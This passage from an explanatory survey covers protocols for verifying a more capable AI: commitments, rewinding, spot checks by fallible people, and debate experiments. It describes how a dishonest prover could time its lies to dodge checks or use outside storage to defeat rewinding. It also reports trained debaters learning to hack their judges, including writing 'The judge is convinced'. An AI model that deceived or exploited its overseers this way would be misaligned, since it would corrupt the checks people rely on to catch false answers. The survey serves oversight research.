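Spot checks also fail if Alice can wait to see what the judge will check. Suppose again that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption and Alice says that only 49 do. If the judge asks about 16 papers, she can report those truthfully and put all 17 lies among the other 83, so the judge finds nothing wrong. If she had committed to all 99 reports beforehand, the same 16 checks would have had about a 95% chance of catching a lie.

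So Alice has to commit to her answers before she learns which ones the judge will check. She can write down her answers for 99 papers, but the judge has no time to read a list of a billion judgments, so Chen and colleagues have her send a Merkle hash, a short fingerprint of the whole list. She can later reveal any single entry with a short proof that it belongs to the list. To change an entry, she would have to find a different list with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, but only if her computing power is limited.

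The judge also needs to know that the committed answers lead to the output Alice claims. This is easier to check, because once she has written down what people would say, the rest is an ordinary calculation, such as counting to 49, which existing proof systems can handle.

Checking is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer may first decide whether a study is relevant, and then whether its method is sound. If Alice lies about relevance, she changes which questions come next, and she may answer them all truthfully. Chen and colleagues therefore count an answer as false only if it is wrong for the question that Alice's earlier answers led to. The Merkle version still needs only about 1/ε checks. They also have a version that is secure even if Alice has unlimited computing power. There, she sends a checksum for each level of questions, and the number of checks grows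 with the number of levels.

Chen and colleagues found another way around the impossibility result that doesn't require the task to be robust. It applies when the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree in at most 100 points. If Alice commits to a false polynomial of that degree over a million possible points, it is wrong almost everywhere, so one random query exposes her at least 99.99% of the time. In the parity example, she could get away with one false answer because it left the other 999 intact, which she can't do here. Any database can be converted into this form. Nobody knows how to do this for a person's judgment, though Chen and colleagues see their result as a first step toward oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

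### Restoring the model to a saved state

A fingerprint can stop Alice from adapting her answers. Guan and colleagues describe a simpler method, which they call rewinding, for a judge who controls the computer running her. The judge lets Alice finish her work, saves a snapshot of her state, and asks about paper 17. The judge restores the snapshot before each further question, such as one about paper 62.

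When the judge asks about paper 62, Alice is in the same state she was in before the question about paper 17. Her answer can depend on the question and the snapshot, but not on what else the judge has asked. So for every possible question there is already one answer she would give, and these answers form a fixed list, even though she never wrote it down. She can't adjust her lies to avoid the other checks, because she doesn't know what they are.

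The snapshot has to include the source of Alice's random choices. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so without this the same question could get a different answer after each restore.

As in the Merkle version, the judge must also check that Alice's answers lead to her output. Alice encodes a record of the whole calculation with an error-correcting code, so any two valid records differ in many places. The judge can then detect an invalid record by reading a few places, rewinding Alice before each read. In one run of the basic protocol, Alice gets a false output accepted with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power. Twenty-six runs, each starting from the original snapshot, reduce this to less than one in a trillion. The judge must also study the description of the calculation once in advance, but can reuse that work for every input.

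Guan and colleagues see it as an advantage that rewinding avoids cryptography, now that AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are. If those results are right, there is also a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption.

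Rewinding can also be faster than cryptography. Flock is an existing proof system that handles ordinary calculations without an oracle. When Guan and colleagues replaced its cryptography with rewinding, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from needing a lower level of security. Someone attacking the original Flock can keep trying in private until a forged proof works, but a rewound model gets only one attempt per run, and the judge sees it.

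The guarantee fails if the model has storage outside the snapshot. An agent that can write to a file could record that the judge has asked about paper 17, then read the file after the restore. Most agents that do useful work can write files, search the web or send messages, so the judge would have to cut off these channels during the questioning or restore them too.

### Seventy-six queries instead of 67 million

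Guan and colleagues tried their protocol on handwritten digits. The oracle was a network that guesses a digit from six inked pixels, the same kind that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The computation drew many random sets of six pixels from one image, checked whether the network classified each set as a particular digit, and reported whether it did so for most of them. The number of sets ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

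| Sets of pixels | Judge's queries to the network | Judge's time, compared with running the computation | Prover's time, compared with running the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.2 times | 61 times |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

These are medians over up to 50 images, with the chance of accepting a false output set below one in a trillion. The judge consistently needed about 76 queries because ε stayed at about 0.31. With that ε, 77 random checks would miss every false answer less than once in two trillion attempts. Since the number of queries follows from this arithmetic, the experiment really measured computing time.

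The judge began to save time at about seven million sets. This threshold is higher than it would be in practice, because Guan and colleagues had calculated the network's answers in advance and each query was a quick table lookup. If each query took a second of a large model's time, or a minute of a person's, making only 76 queries would save time with far fewer sets. The prover's 60-fold overhead, which comes from doing algebra on the record of the calculation, would also matter little if the queries were slow.

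Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this computation didn't need their protocol. A judge who wants to know whether most of 67 million answers are yes can sample about 76 of them without a prover. The protocol is useful when a computation does more than count the answers, or uses them to choose its next questions, but this one only counted them. Guan and colleagues also picked images for which ε was at least 1/8 in the smallest computation, so the test doesn't show how often real tasks are robust. In the published timings, saving and restoring the prover takes no time, although every restore of a real model requires copying its state.

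When the oracle is a person, the model also has to predict every answer the person would give, and the judge rejects the output if even one checked answer is wrong. A model that mispredicts 1% of human judgments would fail at least one of 76 checks 53% of the time, even if its output is robust to those errors and therefore correct. The judge could allow a few mismatches, which would be safe when a false output requires 31% of the answers to be false, but much less safe when it requires only 2%.

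### When the person makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks a claim needs when the person doing them can make mistakes.

In their example, a model's conference schedule has no conflicts if every session takes place when its room and speakers are available, and no two overlapping sessions share a room or speaker. The organizer lists every requirement before talking to the model, so nothing the model says can affect the list. In each round, the organizer picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organizer rejects the schedule and ends the review.

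Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks just one, *q* is 19/20, or 0.95. Let *c* be the smallest chance that the person carries out a check correctly. A false claim then fails with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), because it fails whenever the check would expose the fault and the person does the check properly. Its chance of passing is therefore at most

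1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Zhang and colleagues call this the false-pass bound. With *q* = 0.95, the bound is 0.95 for a person who never makes a mistake and 0.955 for one who gets 90% of checks right.

The organizer keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by the false-pass bound after each passed check. The organizer accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk of accepting a false claim that the organizer will tolerate. For δ = 0.05, the score has to reach 20.

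This works for the same reason that nobody can expect to get rich from fair bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on the schedule passing each check, at odds that would be fair if a false claim passed 95% of the time. If the schedule has a conflict, the gambler can't expect to come out ahead, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however the model adapts its replies, and the organizer doesn't have to settle the number of rounds beforehand. (A score of 20 doesn't mean that the schedule is 95% likely to be sound. That would also depend on how often models produce sound schedules.)

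Adding checks can also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule, because the schedule must pass every one. If the model always supplies the right records, that chance is *c*ⁿ after *n* checks.

| Checks done correctly | Passes needed for δ = 0.05 | Guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 59 | 94% |
| 99% | 60 | 55% |
| 90% | 66 | less than 0.1% |

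A person who gets one check in ten wrong needs only seven more passes than a perfect checker, but there is almost no assurance that they will ever accept a sound schedule. The last column shows the worst case, in which every mistake makes a sound schedule fail. A person whose only mistakes are overlooking problems would accept every sound schedule, but an organizer who doesn't know what kind of mistakes the person makes can't count on that.

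The organizer can easily repair some of the damage by taking a second look whenever a check fails and rejecting the schedule only if the check fails again. If each look is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the organizer misses a real conflict more often, so the review needs 73 passes. But the minimum chance of accepting a sound schedule rises from less than 0.1% to 48%.

With only 20 requirements, checking each one once would be better than drawing from the list at random 59 times. Random draws become worthwhile when a false claim has to break many requirements. If every bad schedule broke at least five of the 20, a person who does 99% of checks correctly would need only 11 random checks to pass before accepting a schedule, and would accept a sound one at least 90% of the time, to the nearest percent. Robustness therefore reduces both the number of checks a fallible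 person needs and the chance that they reject something true by mistake.

Random drawing also seems wasteful when the checker already suspects a problem. An organizer who notices that Lee is both giving a keynote and sitting on a panel will want to ask about that. Zhang and colleagues allow such questions as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random draw and the model can't tell which kind of question it is getting. But the organizer's hunches, however good, don't strengthen the guarantee. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who does 90% of checks correctly, purely random checking takes 332 passes. If only a fifth of the questions are random, it takes 1,663.

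The hardest number to justify is *c*. It has to hold in every round, whatever the model does, even if it lays out accurate records so confusingly that people misread them. Zhang and colleagues say an average success rate from a user study wouldn't establish this. The guarantee also covers only the requirements on the list. If the organizer forgets that speakers need time to walk between buildings, no number of checks will reveal the problem.

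### Five small checks or one large one

A person could instead check the whole claim at once. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on an example in which a model has supplied the product C of two 20 × 20 matrices, A and B. (They use arithmetic modulo 101 to keep the numbers small.) Checking the whole claim means multiplying A and B and comparing the result with C.

The small check is a method that Freivalds published in 1977. The person selects each column of C with probability one half and adds up the selected columns. They then add up the same columns of B and multiply A by that total. If C is right, the two results are equal.

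Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Their product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the model gives the last entry as 9. If the person picks only the first column, both methods give (4, 10) and the error goes unnoticed. If the person picks only the second column, C gives (4, 9), while A times the second column of B gives (4, 8). Half of all selections include the second column, and any of these exposes the error. The same reasoning works for larger matrices, so *q* is at most 1/2 wherever the errors are.

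This is a much better check than drawing one of 20 requirements, where *q* was 0.95. Each small check has a chance of catching any false product, wherever the error is. Five small checks also take fewer additions and multiplications (11,700) than multiplying the matrices (15,600).

Zhang and colleagues want to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

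| Method | Accepts a false product at most | Accepts a correct product at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication would catch every false product if the person did it perfectly, but under their assumptions the person gets it wrong 6.2% of the time, which is too often. Each small check is weaker, but a false product has to pass all five. Four checks would let too many false products through, and six would reject too many correct ones.

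This works only if the small checks are very easy. For five checks to catch enough false products, the person has to do each one correctly at least 90.1% of the time. To avoid rejecting too many correct products, the person has to be right 98.9% of the time, assuming the model supplies usable figures 99% of the time. Someone doing the full multiplication needs to be right only 95% of the time. So splitting a check helps when the pieces are so much easier that people rarely get them wrong, and when each piece has a good chance of exposing a false claim by itself. Ought's judges, who disagreed widely about single steps of an argument, were probably well below 98.9%.

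The comparison is also close, and it rests on invented numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe the difficulty of a check by its "cognitive load", and they gave the full multiplication a load of 0.20. If they had given it 0.10, the full multiplication would accept a false product at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 96.6% of the time. It would then meet both targets and beat the small checks at accepting correct products.

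### Simulations without people

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one language model gave an answer with supporting claims, and another accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. The first model could defend or change its answer. No people took part. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the second model accepted the original answer unchanged. The questions were multiple-choice and came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder.

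| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted unchanged | Right answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 73% |

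The results varied with the task and the pair of models. On the science questions, Haiku accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. On the harder exam, it did slightly worse than it would have by accepting answers at random. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. Even the better pair on that exam accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

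In another test, they told Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defenses, and 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. Both rates are fairly low, but they tested only two simple instructions, whereas the theorems cover every strategy a model might try.

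The simulations don't test the theorems. The checking model chose its own questions, drew nothing at random and kept no score, so the chance that a wrong answer would fail was unknown. The simulations also can't provide a value for *c*, which depends on how people read, tire and lose track. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring *c* by giving people the same total time to check the same claims in three ways: as one large check, as small checks with all the evidence laid out, and as small checks with evidence they have to request from the model.

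## Human judges who read only quotations or short arguments

Zhang and colleagues used a language model in place of the person who checks the answer. Other researchers have used people, most often with QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters have an advantage over the judge because only they read the text, not because they are more capable. The judge has to choose between two answers based on what the debaters say and quote.

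### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The first results were discouraging. In two experiments published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges a limited time to read extracts from a text and human-written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. One experiment had a single turn of debate and the other had two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

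*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results a year later. Its first author, Julian Michael, describes the setup in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could support their claims with certified quotations, so the judge knew that the quoted words appeared in the story. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but Kenton and colleagues note that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced them.

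The researchers also looked at why judges chose wrong answers. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater could have made better use of the story. In 29% of those debates, the dishonest debater appealed to the judge's false intuition, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after one round. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 against stopping too early.

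Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate to work with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one it rated most persuasive. The two debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument, so the judge read at most 900 words about a story that was typically about 7,000 tokens long. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly.

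Khan and colleagues hired 30 judges and kept 21 after training. They selected people who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, without looking at how often the judges were right. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test.

| What the judge had | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
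| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The human figures in the first and last rows come from other tests. The first is from people who answered a separate set of 24 questions without help, and the last, 89%, is from the QuALITY paper. Still, 88% is high for judges who hadn't read the story.

In half of the conditions, the judge could question the models after each round. In the others, the judge read a finished transcript, which for consultancy included questions from GPT-4-Turbo. Judges of debates were equally accurate either way. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions let a judge steer the debate toward whatever seems most doubtful. Using finished transcripts also saves time, since nobody has to wait for the judge between rounds.

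Better debaters also helped. Human judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters. With model judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, since it rewards persuasiveness, but earlier training had already inclined the models to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

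### Why the judges were wrong

Judges gave the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, 161 times in all. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of each mistake and recorded its causes, sometimes more than one.

| Cause of the mistake | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
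| The side with the right answer didn't respond adequately to its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotations couldn't easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread something or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| The right answer required a large inference from the text | 4% | 14% |

In most of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the story contained a sentence that would have proved the right answer or refuted the wrong one, but the debater didn't quote it. Some debaters repeated an earlier quotation instead of looking for a new one. A more capable debater might avoid these mistakes, but it would have more trouble when no short quotation can show the right answer, as with the film review in Ought's experiment whose tone was clear only from a whole paragraph.

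A consultant defending the wrong answer could quote passages that seemed to support it and leave out the ones that didn't. Judges asked about contrary evidence, but often couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none to find.

### The importance of quotations

Quotations may explain more of this success than arguments do. Sixteen of the judges answered a questionnaire partway through the study, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it saw both, and least accurate when it saw only arguments.

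*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise notes that debate can beat consultancy in these experiments by showing the judge hidden evidence. Revealing evidence is useful, but it doesn't show that people can follow a difficult argument and find the flaw in it. Khan and colleagues also point out that their judges weighed a whole transcript, whereas in the 2018 proposal the judge settles a single sub-claim.

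Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. Khan and colleagues therefore expect useful debates to depend on evidence that judges can trust, such as experimental data in physics or simulations in mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 experiments with language models as judges. When an article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except the weakest, a small model called Gemma7B. Debate helped much less when the judges could see everything the debaters saw.

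On text questions without a hidden article, the debaters were two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the result depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Gemma7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. The middle two judges were closest to the position of a person supervising a more capable model, and they gained little or nothing. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, though one would expect the later rounds to matter if judges were learning from the objections and replies.

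Kenton and colleagues remained fairly optimistic. They suspected that training had prepared the models to answer questions but not to judge debates, and they recommended trying human judges. In Khan's experiment, people had been more accurate than the models under every protocol.

### What if the consultant is usually right?

Half the consultants in these experiments had to defend a wrong answer. A real assistant would normally give the answer it rates most likely to be correct, which makes it a much harder baseline for debate to beat. Kenton and colleagues tested this with open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. On the questions with a hidden article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, and its judges were more accurate than judges of a debate in which one side had chosen its answer in the same way.

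In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Debate made them much better at noticing when the model had chosen a wrong answer, though somewhat less likely to accept a right one. For training, catching wrong answers may matter more than overall accuracy, because a judge who always agrees with the model only reinforces the answers the model already gives.

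*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of 192 people with those of a model on questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could talk to GPT-3.5, and half the participants also saw its one-turn arguments for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. The difference between 73% and 75% isn't statistically significant, but participants could have done as well by accepting the model's answers.

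Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people using any scalable oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. They tested only simple protocols, and they don't take their results as evidence against longer debates.

### Longer debates without a source text

The most recent large study used longer debates but no hidden story and no verified quotations. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, black holes and supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true. The 507 participants across five experiments were not experts and were instructed not to look anything up.

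Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate was no longer than 600 words.

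One debate was about US policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which limited an existing market, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then given up. The honest debater mentioned Concorde, a supersonic airliner that entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Unless judges remember Concorde, which would settle the question immediately, they have to choose between two confident accounts without being able to check either.

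| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

Debate significantly improved accuracy. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and only four switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds, but in no consistent direction, with 16 people switching to the true statement and 18 to the false one. This would be expected if people tended to believe whichever consultant they got. Consultancy also made people considerably more confident, so a protocol can increase confidence without improving accuracy.

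Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because the two debate groups ended with almost the same accuracy. The evidence for this is weak. The third group answered a different question after the debate, and its final score wasn't significantly better than chance.

### How good is 57.6%?

After the debate, 39 of the 92 people still chose the false statement, so the judges were right 57.6% of the time, which is far from reliable. If a laboratory used their verdicts to train a model, more than two in five would reward the wrong answer.

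It isn't clear that these judges did better than guessing. If 92 people each chose by tossing a coin, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 of them picked the true statement. The experiment does show that debate improved the judges' answers, but their accuracy started below 50%. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic, and had written the false statements to sound plausible.

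People who began with a true general belief went from 61.7% correct to 70.2%. Those who began with a false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%, a much larger gain that still left most of them wrong. Each group had fewer than 50 people, and neither change was statistically significant by itself.

Khan's judges may have done so much better, at 88%, for several reasons. They had training and practice, and they read longer arguments. They also had verified quotations, whereas an invented date in one of Carro's debates would look just like a real one. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each difference mattered, but the quotations probably mattered a lot, because Khan's judges relied heavily on them.

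Keeping only the verdicts in which the judge is confident can make them more reliable. In Khan's debates without questions from the judge, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts from two of their debate experiments, a confidence cutoff of 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A cutoff of 85 raised it only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

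The task also differed from those that most need scalable oversight. Carro and colleagues chose questions that were hard because people didn't know the facts, and none required a long chain of reasoning. No domain experts checked the statements. The debaters also had to stay consistent with an assigned view of the whole topic, so the one defending the false statement about US policy had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A dishonest debater with a free choice could have picked a position that was easier to defend.

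### What judges already believe

Rahman and colleagues had studied the effect of judges' existing beliefs a year earlier, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people are more likely to have firm opinions. They compared judges who held mainstream views with skeptics, using both people and language models as judges. Carro and colleagues, who adapted this design, report that debate helped people less in Rahman's study than in their own, but Carro's judges started with lower accuracy and so had more room to improve.

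They also changed the setup so that each person judged only one debate. This makes the results easier to interpret, because what someone learned from one debate couldn't affect their verdict on another.

Judges can also get a belief from the model they are checking. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to difficult questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average they became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it, but that is weak evidence when someone doesn't know the subject well enough to recognize a contradiction. The result suggests that judges should read a debate before learning which answer the model prefers.

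The language models in Carro's study posed a different problem because they could often answer correctly before reading the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some of the models to hold true or false views about the general topic. Debate still gave mixed results. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed, becoming slightly more accurate when it had a true belief and slightly less accurate when it had a false one. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind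 if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

### Does it help to have several judges?

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three after the experiment, so the members of a group never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving confident people more weight raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study, though this was only two more groups than a plain majority vote got right.

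The improvement from voting is about what we would expect if the judges made their errors independently. Three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time would reach a correct majority 61% of the time, and reaching 95% would take more than a hundred of them. Starting with better judges makes a much bigger difference. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

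In another of Carro's experiments, discussing a debate didn't help people judge it more accurately. After reading the debate, some participants talked about it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Other participants discussed the debate with two language models, which argued for opposite statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

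### Debaters that learn a judge's weaknesses

The debaters in these experiments never practiced on their human judges. In training, a debater would instead play many games and receive a reward each time it convinced the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or try bribes and threats. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it.

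*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, according to Carro and colleagues' summary, that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting errors that people make predictably. Researchers now call this judge hacking.

A low average error rate gives little protection against a dishonest debater who can choose which claims are judged. Suppose most people get the same one claim in a hundred wrong. A judge will nearly always do well on a claim picked at random. But if the debater can steer the debate toward any of 100 claims, there is a 63% chance that most people would misjudge at least one of them, and the debater only has to find it. Debates that repeatedly divide a claim, as in the 2018 game, give the debater many chances to do this. Carro's 57.6% is an average over statements that the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how people would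 do against a debater that could choose for itself.

Models can already learn to exploit the language models that judge them. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, point out that debate training changes the debaters but not the judge, so strong debaters may learn to exploit a weaker judge. In their experiment, the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to hack the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without an opponent in 2026, it learned to include statements like "The judge is convinced" in its solutions.

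More rounds of debate seem to make model judges harder to exploit. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, letting the first debater reply to its critic partly made up for using a weaker judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* also found that, in settings where judge hacking occurred, longer debates had less of it.

Human judges may have different weaknesses from model judges. Khan and colleagues found that model judges preferred longer arguments and often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, which people rarely did when judging debates. The debaters that most persuaded model judges weren't always the most persuasive to people. A debater trained against a model judge might therefore learn tricks that don't work on people, and a test with model judges might miss tricks that mislead people.

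### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury could reduce judge hacking. A trick that exploits one person's misconception may fail on the others, who can then outvote that person. If each judge is independently wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three judges is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority vote of seven about 3%.

Those figures depend on jurors making errors independently, but a debater in training would have an incentive to look for mistakes that most jurors share. A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, which is harder to arrange than adding more jurors.

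Carro and colleagues tested this with juries of language models. They instructed some judges in each jury to hold a true general belief and the others a false one, with one more judge on one side than the other. Uniform juries consisted only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed juries drew on five models from three companies. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds and could then change their answers.

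| Jury | Minority judges with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with a false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform juries, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave in to the majority more often than those with false beliefs, even though they had been more confident before the discussion. This conflicts with the hope that truth has an advantage in argument, but it may only mean that the models stuck more rigidly to the instruction to hold a false belief. When most members of a uniform jury of three had a true belief, requiring them to agree lowered the jury's accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%.

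The pattern reversed in the mixed juries, though for juries of three the difference between uniform and mixed could be due to chance. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed juries of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform juries of the same size fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Carro and colleagues also gave each judge in the mixed juries a demographic persona, including a religion, race and political affiliation, so the improvement might have come from the personas, the different models or both.

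## One objection for the judge to verify

Most of the debates so far had several rounds of argument. In the simplest protocol, a model answers a question, a critic says whether the answer is right and why, and the judge gives a verdict. In the 1,000-step derivation, the critic would point to step 618 and explain the fault, and nobody would reply. The judge can see the whole question and answer, so the critic can only tell the judge where to look, since there is no hidden story to quote from.

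In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues studied critiques written by models, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues did the same for code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders's team also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize. It isn't obvious which effect will be stronger as models improve.

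### Five pairs of models

In May 2026 Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal published a test of whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. The researchers tested three pairs of models on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is right if it passes hidden tests, and two pairs on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored cells before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the result on a new grid.

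The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic and nobody had to argue for an answer they thought was wrong.

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge who accepts everything can look accurate when most answers are right. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *d* the number of wrong answers it rejects, *b* the number of wrong answers it accepts, and *c* the number of right answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores:

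- for right answers, 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)
- for wrong answers, 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because the F1 score for wrong answers is zero. A judge who catches 15 of the 25 wrong answers and rejects five right ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.78.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, consultancy | The same, debate |
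|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
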